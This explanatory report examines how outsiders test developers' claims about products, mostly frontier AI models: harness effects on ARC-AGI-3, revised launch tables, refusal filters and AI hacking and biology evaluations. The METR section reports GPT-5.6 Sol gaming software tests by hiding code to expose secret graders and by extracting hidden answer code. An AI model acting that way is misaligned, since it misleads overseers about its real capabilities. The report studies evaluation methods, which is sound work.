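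Part of such a range can come from how people run the test. The model updates each patient's score throughout the stay, but many testers use only the highest score. This can make the model look better than it is, because the highest score may come too late to help or may reflect what doctors have already noticed. For example, if a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, a model that reads drug records may raise the score, and a tester would then credit the model with the doctor's insight.

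Epic released a second version in November 2022. The first had used one formula with the same weights at every hospital. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second combines many decision trees, is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a newer international definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, much better than most people would have expected from the first version's record. But performance still varied a lot between institutions, and staff had to deal with many false alarms.

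A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hospital stays involve sepsis, and a model flags 80 per cent of those and 15 per cent of the others. It would raise 40 correct alarms and about 142 false ones, so only 22 per cent of its alarms would be right. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs to know that percentage as well as the AUC.

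### What each route could not reach

| Route | What outsiders could do | What they could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's machine (D-Wave, 2014) | Choose the problems and collect new data | Runs shorter than 20 microseconds, or a better-calibrated chip |
| Disclosed data (Microsoft) | Repeat the analysis and change its settings | The devices, and any measurements nobody disclosed |
| A hospital's own records (Epic) | Compare scores with real patients' outcomes | The developer's training data, and outcomes without the alerts |

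Outsiders had the most freedom with the customer's machine, because they could choose tests that the maker might not have wanted. They could also work around some of the machine's faults. The couplings on the D-Wave chip were typically off by about 5 per cent, so Rønnow and colleagues entered each problem in as many as 16 equivalent forms to average out the errors. But they could not shorten the runs, so they could not tell whether the hint of a speed-up on some problems was real.

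Disclosed data can mislead when they omit relevant measurements. The 2018 Majorana result looked convincing until Frolov and Mourik obtained readings omitted from the published figure, and they depended on the Delft group to supply them. Legg could show that the choice of range affected the test, but not why Microsoft had chosen those ranges. He asked whether Microsoft had unreported measurements of the same devices. Only Microsoft, or reviewers given access under an agreement, can answer that. AI developers now give some auditors this kind of access.

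Hospital records are harder for a vendor to withhold, and they show how a product performs in actual use. They are less useful for judging whether its warnings help. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the successful warning will look like a false alarm in the records. A hospital could test whether the alerts help by randomly assigning some wards to receive them.

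Companies can also change the product while outsiders are still testing it. After the tensor-network paper appeared, D-Wave extended its cubic-lattice simulations from 432 qubits to 3,367 on a newer processor. Majorana 2 uses lead instead of the aluminium in the devices Legg examined. Each hospital trains its own copy of Epic's second version, so even a thorough test at one hospital cannot show how well another hospital's copy works.

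## Outside tests of what frontier models can do

Outsiders can test most frontier models because developers sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions to a model and collect the answers. But the model stays on the developer's computers, and the tester has to make several choices that the developer may have made differently. If the tester's and developer's scores differ, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may have measured different things.

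### Choices that change the score

Outside testers need to know which version of a model produced the company's published score. According to BusinessGhana, Meta admitted in 2025 that it had promoted scores for a version that differed from the one it had given developers. If the released version scores lower in an outside test, the published score may still be accurate, but for a version that customers can't get.

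The harness can matter even more. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of small video games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one built by researchers. On another game it scored 0.0 per cent either way.

Computing limits also affect the result. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 5.5 per cent on an internal hacking test that allowed 300 turns. According to a footnote, the model reached 11.5 per cent when it ran into fewer limits.

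The two sides may also have used different questions. In the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.8 per cent on a private set of 55.

A model's score also depends on how the tester treats refusals. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 57 of the other 60 correctly, it scores 57 per cent if refusals count as errors and 95 per cent if the tester leaves them out.

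Even if the tester copies all of these choices, chance will cause some difference. If a model has probability *p* of answering each of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score, or the typical size of the chance variation, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 50 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If a model's true accuracy is 50 per cent, its scores on two separate sets of 100 questions would differ by more than 14 points about one time in twenty.

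### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The player of an ARC-AGI-3 game sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two of them solved. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent.

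The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many scores 25 per cent on that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Credit for beating the baseline is capped. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

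A model that scores 62.7 per cent could therefore have solved every game, taking about 26 per cent more actions than people needed on each level, since 1 ÷ 1.26² ≈ 0.63. If every game had five levels, a model could also score about 67 per cent without finishing any game, by matching people on the first four levels of each, which carry 10/15 of the weight.

ARC Prize originally gave every model the same minimal harness, to measure the model's intelligence rather than the ingenuity of people who had built software for these games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in this harness in July 2026.

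OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the model's low score to two features of the test harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

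ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the objection. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that were custom-made for the test or contained knowledge of it. But he thought general settings available to every API customer were fair, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

The claim in The Decoder's headline was less secure, because OpenAI's 38.3 per cent came from the public games and Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent from the private ones. ARC Prize's 2026 paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult, but the organisation's testing policy describes the public ones as harder. Opus 5 had also run at only one level of reasoning effort because the testing window was short, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

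When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the private games in two harnesses. One was the standard harness, in which the model chooses what notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's own settings to keep the hidden reasoning and compact long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort (costs here are to the nearest $100):

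| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

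The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent shows how much the model benefits from keeping its earlier reasoning. The settings are available to any customer and contain no information about the games, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. The 62.7 per cent isn't the model's "true" score either. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test in that respect. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface.

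Oddly, the table shows Astra doing twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps with no reasoning effort it put more of its working into the notes, which the harness preserved. Chance could also explain part of the gap, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so any comparison with other models needs to account for the spending limits on their runs.

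OpenAI's launch table listed a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra had used OpenAI's harness and GPT-5.6 Sol the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched comparison.

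TNW's headline goes too far, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3 per cent with much the same two settings, although that was on the public games. The harness raised both models' scores, but Astra scored far higher than its predecessor with or without the harness.

According to TNW, OpenAI declared that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun, on the basis of the 99.9 per cent score. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve them in the standard harness, where Astra fell well short.

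Another reason for caution is that neither of Astra's scores can rule out training on similar puzzles. A developer can generate these in huge numbers, and training a model on them makes a test of learning more like a test of practice. ARC Prize suspected that this had happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier tests, after Google's Gemini 3 used their numerical colour code without having been told it.

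By November three developers had models scoring above 97 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmark no longer distinguished much between the leaders. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Astra's score from the Provider Adapter in the same column as GPT-5.6 Sol's from the standard harness. It names neither harness, although ARC Prize had promised to label them, so readers can easily make the same mistaken comparison there as in OpenAI's table.

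### The edits to OpenAI's table

OpenAI's launch table also changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. The first copy, from the afternoon of 3 September, listed Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test as 4.2 per cent. Three hours later the figure was 2 per cent, and by the next day it was 4.2 per cent again.

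On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 per cent and then rose to 83. OpenAI later restored the original 87.8. Every score in that row of the table, including the temporary ones, matches a whole number of correct answers out of 41. If the tier has 41 problems, each is worth 2.4 points, and the fall of almost ten points equals four problems.

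The ARC-AGI-3 score changed too. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6 per cent, which is ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published 99.9 per cent is the result at high effort, so OpenAI had probably switched to the best of the six runs. OpenAI states in the announcement that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Taking the maximum makes little difference here, but it can inflate a noisier score. If six equally good runs each had a standard error of 2 points, the best of them would be about 2.5 points too high on average.

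OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates, and that scores on most tests vary by a few points between runs. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by last-minute changes. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, wondered about "benchmaxxing", or re-running tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that OpenAI's system card omitted the number of questions in the test of false statements.

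Several edits favoured Astra, but OpenAI reversed some of them within a day, and other edits raised Anthropic's scores. That looks more like haste than a plan to mislead. The bigger problem is that OpenAI didn't explain each change when it made it. It told Forlini that GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.5 per cent on the hacking test came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. In a footnote, it now calls the lower figure of 5.5 per cent the artefact, because real customers wouldn't face the 300-turn limit. Chen proposes that companies say what changed whenever they revise a score, which would have exposed this contradiction at once.

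### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

An earlier dispute involved another version of FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems assembled by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI reported a score of just over 25 per cent when it demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, while other models scored below 2 per cent. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got about 10 per cent.

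OpenAI had used 180 problems and Epoch AI 290. The standard errors of the two scores were:

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 180) ≈ 3.2 points

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 290) ≈ 1.8 points

The standard error of the difference is √(3.2² + 1.8²), or about 3.7 points. The 15-point gap is about four times that, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 20,000 comparisons.

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or an easier set of problems. Easier problems can't explain the whole gap if OpenAI's 180 problems were all among the later 290. A score of 10 per cent on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, the released model would have scored only 16 per cent on them.

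Differences in the model version and the amount of computing probably explain most of the remaining gap. OpenAI had said in December that its score came from an aggressive computing setting, and its chart also showed a lower result close to the one Epoch AI later found. An OpenAI employee said that the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, confirmed that the released model was a different one. Epoch AI's test therefore narrowed the claim to a prototype using a lot of computing, which may well have scored 25 per cent. The model released to customers scored much lower.

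The episode also raised doubts about the test. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath's development and had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this quiet until it unveiled o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI said there was a verbal agreement not to train on them. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems, and its funding didn't stop Epoch AI from publishing an unwelcome score. But outsiders couldn't check the agreement, and the mathematicians should have been told who was paying.

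### Claude Fable 5 and refused questions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that screened every question for dangerous topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI development. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the trouble the filters caused testers. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any question the filters caught. Through the API, testers got a refusal unless they had chosen to pass such questions to Opus 4.8.

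The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused and one in which every refusal counted as a failure. The score on the company's overall index barely changed, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent and moved the model from second place to 94th.

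These two figures also give a rough idea of Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.6 per cent of all the questions, so the filters must have caught at least that share. They can't have caught more than 44.4 per cent, because Fable 5 answered 55.56 per cent correctly. At most 62.4 per cent of the questions therefore reached Fable 5. Its accuracy on those was at least 55.56 ÷ 62.4, or 89 per cent, which is much higher than a model in 94th place would normally achieve.

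Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the two models' work:

| Tasks counted | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that Fable 5 did alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| All tasks, including those that Opus 4.8 took over | 22.0% | 24.0% |

Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 per cent of the tasks it took over from Fable 5. The testers had to search for these tasks because the software recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Anyone who missed the log entries would have attributed Opus 4.8's results to Fable 5.

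The right rule depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone choosing a product should include the substitute's answers, because that is what customers receive. A tester measuring Fable 5's own capability should leave them out, but the remaining questions are no longer a fair sample if the filters mostly remove biology and chemistry questions. Counting refusals as failures mainly measures how often the filters intervene, and Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time.

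In its launch table for Astra, OpenAI handled refusals by Anthropic's models in three ways. On a health test, a substitute model answered the questions that Fable 5.1 refused. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three science tests because they refused most of the questions. On one hacking test, it used scores from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. Each choice is defensible and OpenAI disclosed them all, but a reader who skips the footnotes could think that each column shows the results of a single model.

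Some testers could not run their tests. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their questions and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to test the model on those terms, because it requires developers to keep no data from its tests so that its private games stay private. It later listed scores for Fable 5 on its two older tests, but none for ARC-AGI-3.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating

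Fable 5's testers had to decide how to count missing answers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, faced a similar choice about dishonest answers when it set out to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

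| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, 57 per cent if the tester leaves those tasks out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The 50 per cent horizon is below 20 hours under the usual rule and above it under the other two. METR has few very long tasks, so how it marks a handful of them can change the estimate a lot.

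Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is reasonable but less independent than METR's own test, because OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and had to approve the text before publication.

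### When the two scores agree

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often developers' scores hold up. For a broader check, Epoch AI compared eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own test results for the same models.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
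|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is larger than one standard error, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. However, testing the models one at a time could miss a small bias that they all share. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. For the other seven models, the average difference is +1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0. The data are consistent with no exaggeration, or with an average exaggeration of up to about 3 points.

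Epoch AI's test is also somewhat lenient, because its standard errors allow for chance in the choice of questions. Both sides used the same questions, so much of that variation should cancel out. Still, any exaggeration was tiny compared with the gap on FrontierMath.

GPQA Diamond is easy to repeat because the questions are multiple-choice and the model needs no tools or long memory. The agreement is good evidence that these companies did not invent their GPQA scores. It is much weaker evidence about results on tests like ARC-AGI-3, where the harness can change the score by more than 30 points.

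### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Outsiders' tests can be faulty too. In June 2025 a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which challenged claims about "reasoning" models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The team gave the models increasingly hard puzzles. Beyond a certain difficulty, accuracy fell to zero, and the models began to reason less, although they had room to reason more. Many commentators took this as proof that such models cannot really reason.

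One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *N* disks needs at least 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to write out each move. In another, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be left with whom.

Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. The most damaging objection was that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet Apple's team had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. This is a plain error, but it affects only the larger versions of the puzzle, and the models had also failed on some versions that could be solved.

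Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but this only partly explains their failures. They were limited to about 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. If each move takes ten tokens, the answer needs about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, so no model could have written it out for 13. But the models were already failing at around ten disks, where the answer needs only about 10,000 tokens, though their reasoning also used some of the space.

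When Lawsen asked models for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, they produced one that worked. They could evidently write the method as code, which counts against the broad conclusion that they could not reason about the puzzle. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but by then many people had cited it as a serious refutation.

A Spanish group then repeated both experiments. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) reports that models easily solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the group used only solvable versions. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because with so many pairs a solvable version needs a boat that holds at least four people, and one pair can then ferry the others across, a pair at a time.

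The group's result for the Tower of Hanoi is more informative. The group let the models work in stages, so they never had to fit the whole solution into one answer, but they still began to fail at around eight disks, or 255 moves. Lack of space was therefore not the only cause of the failures. Apple's team had found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which made mistakes in long step-by-step procedures, but it had not shown that their reasoning was an illusion.

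## Outside tests of how dangerous frontier models are

When a developer advertises a high test score, critics suspect it of exaggerating to sell the model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public, and many critics suspected the company of exaggerating the danger for the same reason.

### Anthropic's claim about Mythos

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview as a leap. It ranked the model above all but the most skilled humans at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker could use) and writing exploits (working ways to use them). Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave eleven partners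 and more than 40 other organisations access to the model, with up to $100 million of free use, so they could find and fix flaws before other developers' models caught up.

Outsiders could check very little of this at first. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a friend in cybersecurity who complained that Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model while telling people "you can't evaluate it yourself". Another friend thought it was impossible to tell real concern from fear used as advertising.

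Anthropic did offer one kind of check. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash of the description, a short code computed from the text that changes completely if a single letter changes. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company had written it by April. This stops Anthropic from passing off later discoveries as earlier ones, but it doesn't show how serious the flaws are.

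### Writing exploits

Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), treats claims about writing exploits and claims about finding flaws separately, because a model could improve a lot at one and only a little at the other.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined scores from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. It then fitted a straight line to the index since early 2025 and worked out when a model on that line would have reached Mythos's score. Mythos was about 7 months early (90 per cent interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months early (1 to 5 months). At the low end of its interval, Mythos would be no further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5 appeared to be.

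Seven months is a long time because the trend is so steep. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates models' time horizons on hacking tasks, much as METR does for software tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, after estimating 8 months in the previous November. At the faster rate, seven months of progress would multiply a horizon by:

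2^(7 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 2.8

Time horizons and Epoch AI's index are different measures, so this is only a rough guide. It also means a model exactly on trend would have matched Mythos by about November. If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic's warning gave defenders about seven extra months.

Epoch AI did not run most of these tests. Many of the scores came from documents by OpenAI and Anthropic, and one of the benchmarks was Anthropic's own. But AISI had run its own tests of Mythos, and the results support the same conclusion.

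AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos could not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower".

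Mythos started with access to the simulated networks, which had no human defenders and few defensive tools, and it was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Two versions of the same model

Sceptics soon pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on several benchmarks, and that its release had not led to a disaster. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early checkpoint of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was considerably stronger. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, so even a large difference in ability would hardly show.

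In AISI's tests, the newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had completed "The Last Ones" three times, and with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get six or more about 18 per cent of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation because the newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before. AISI's first evaluation was therefore accurate for the checkpoint it tested but probably understated the capability of the one the partners received.

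### Finding flaws

Epoch AI had more trouble testing the other half of the claim, because it knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish between the best models. It looked instead at how many flaws organisations disclosed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

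The rise began when Mythos arrived, but so did a great deal of money for searching. In the simplest case:

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

An increase of 262 per cent means 3.62 times as many flaws. If spending had doubled, the organisations would have found 1.81 times as many flaws per dollar. If spending had risen 3.62 times, the new model would have been no better than the old ones. This is called confounding, which means that two possible causes changed together and nobody can tell from the total how much each contributed. The easiest flaws also tend to be found first, so spending alone would have had to rise more than 3.62 times to explain the increase. Nobody outside these organisations knows how much they spent before April. Since then, many of them have used free credits, and OpenAI has paid for a similar effort with its own models.

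An experiment could separate the two causes. The testers would choose several dozen programs that nobody had yet searched for flaws with AI, then give Mythos and an older model identical copies, with the same harness and budget. Each model would start afresh, because otherwise the second would find only what the first had missed. The programs' maintainers would judge every report without knowing which model had produced it. The testers could then compare the two models by confirmed flaws per dollar and by the hours maintainers spent on false alarms. Giving the older model a second run with five times the budget would show whether more money can make up for a weaker model.

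The Firefox browser comes closest to such an experiment. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin estimates that Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. They fixed about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they searched with Opus 4.6 in a new harness, and 423 in April, when Mythos found up to 271 of them. Since the program was the same, both the harness and the model seem to have mattered. But the developers may also have run many more searches in April, which could explain part of the increase.

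### The curl result

The best-known evidence against a leap came from curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, describes the episode in his blog post *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Anthropic's programme offered him access to Mythos, but after weeks of delay someone else ran it on curl's 176,000 lines of code and sent him the report.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos "was primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools.

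Stenberg also pointed out that this was a single program, and that the earlier tools had had easier bugs to find. A single scan of some of the most carefully checked code in the world is a hard test of any model. But there were still flaws to find. By the end of May curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, only one of them from the scan, and security reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025. This counts against the idea that Mythos was far ahead of everything else, but the wider warning is no less serious. Stenberg thinks that anyone with time and some curiosity can now find security flaws with AI.

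### Recognising a flaw and finding one

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding software flaws, made a broader challenge. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models, some of which anyone can download. All eight models detected a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully worked out the subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

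A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that finding a needle in a haystack is different from telling a needle from a single straw. Fort had acknowledged that his tests did not involve searching a whole program. Another critic suggested showing the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and AISLE did so and published the results. Six models each examined both versions three times. They reported the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also in 12 of the 18 on the corrected code.

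As with Epic's sepsis alerts, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when real cases are rare. If 10 of a program's 10,000 functions contained flaws, and a model caught all 10 but also flagged two-thirds of the others, only one alarm in 667 would be real. The share of sound functions wrongly flagged may be much lower in ordinary code, since the prompts encouraged the models to look for problems. But even at 1 per cent, only about one alarm in eleven would be real. Stenberg and the internet company Cloudflare both noticed how few false alarms Mythos raised, and Epoch AI thinks this may be its biggest improvement over earlier models.

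AISLE's own record is better evidence than its experiment with small models. Since mid-2025 it has used a range of models to find flaws in heavily checked programs, including all 12 fixed in one release of the encryption library OpenSSL. AISLE later based its case on public credits for such discoveries. The record shows that experts with a good harness could find serious flaws before Mythos existed, but not that they could have done so as cheaply or with as little human help.

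The outside evidence therefore supports Anthropic's claim about exploits and a narrower version of its claim about finding flaws. Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but earlier models were already good at it, and nobody has measured the difference between them on an equal budget.

### The biology trial

Developers also warn that their models could help people without training to make biological weapons. Until 2026 most public evidence on this came from written tests, where models had begun to outscore experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models help people do laboratory work.

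In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that represented the steps of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The team randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the kind of safety filters that later caused many refusals in tests of Claude Fable 5. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Before the trial, the team registered its main measure, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

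| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Probability of so large an AI advantage by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, but the team compared several outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so one low p-value in a subgroup is weak evidence. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

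The trial had much less statistical power than planned. The team had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few participants did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The main result is therefore compatible with the AI giving no help or a good deal of help, though probably not with the very large effect some people feared.

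The study's funding came from Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The registered plan and public code would also make it hard to change the analysis unnoticed. Still, a board that includes funders should not decide whether a study of their industry is published.

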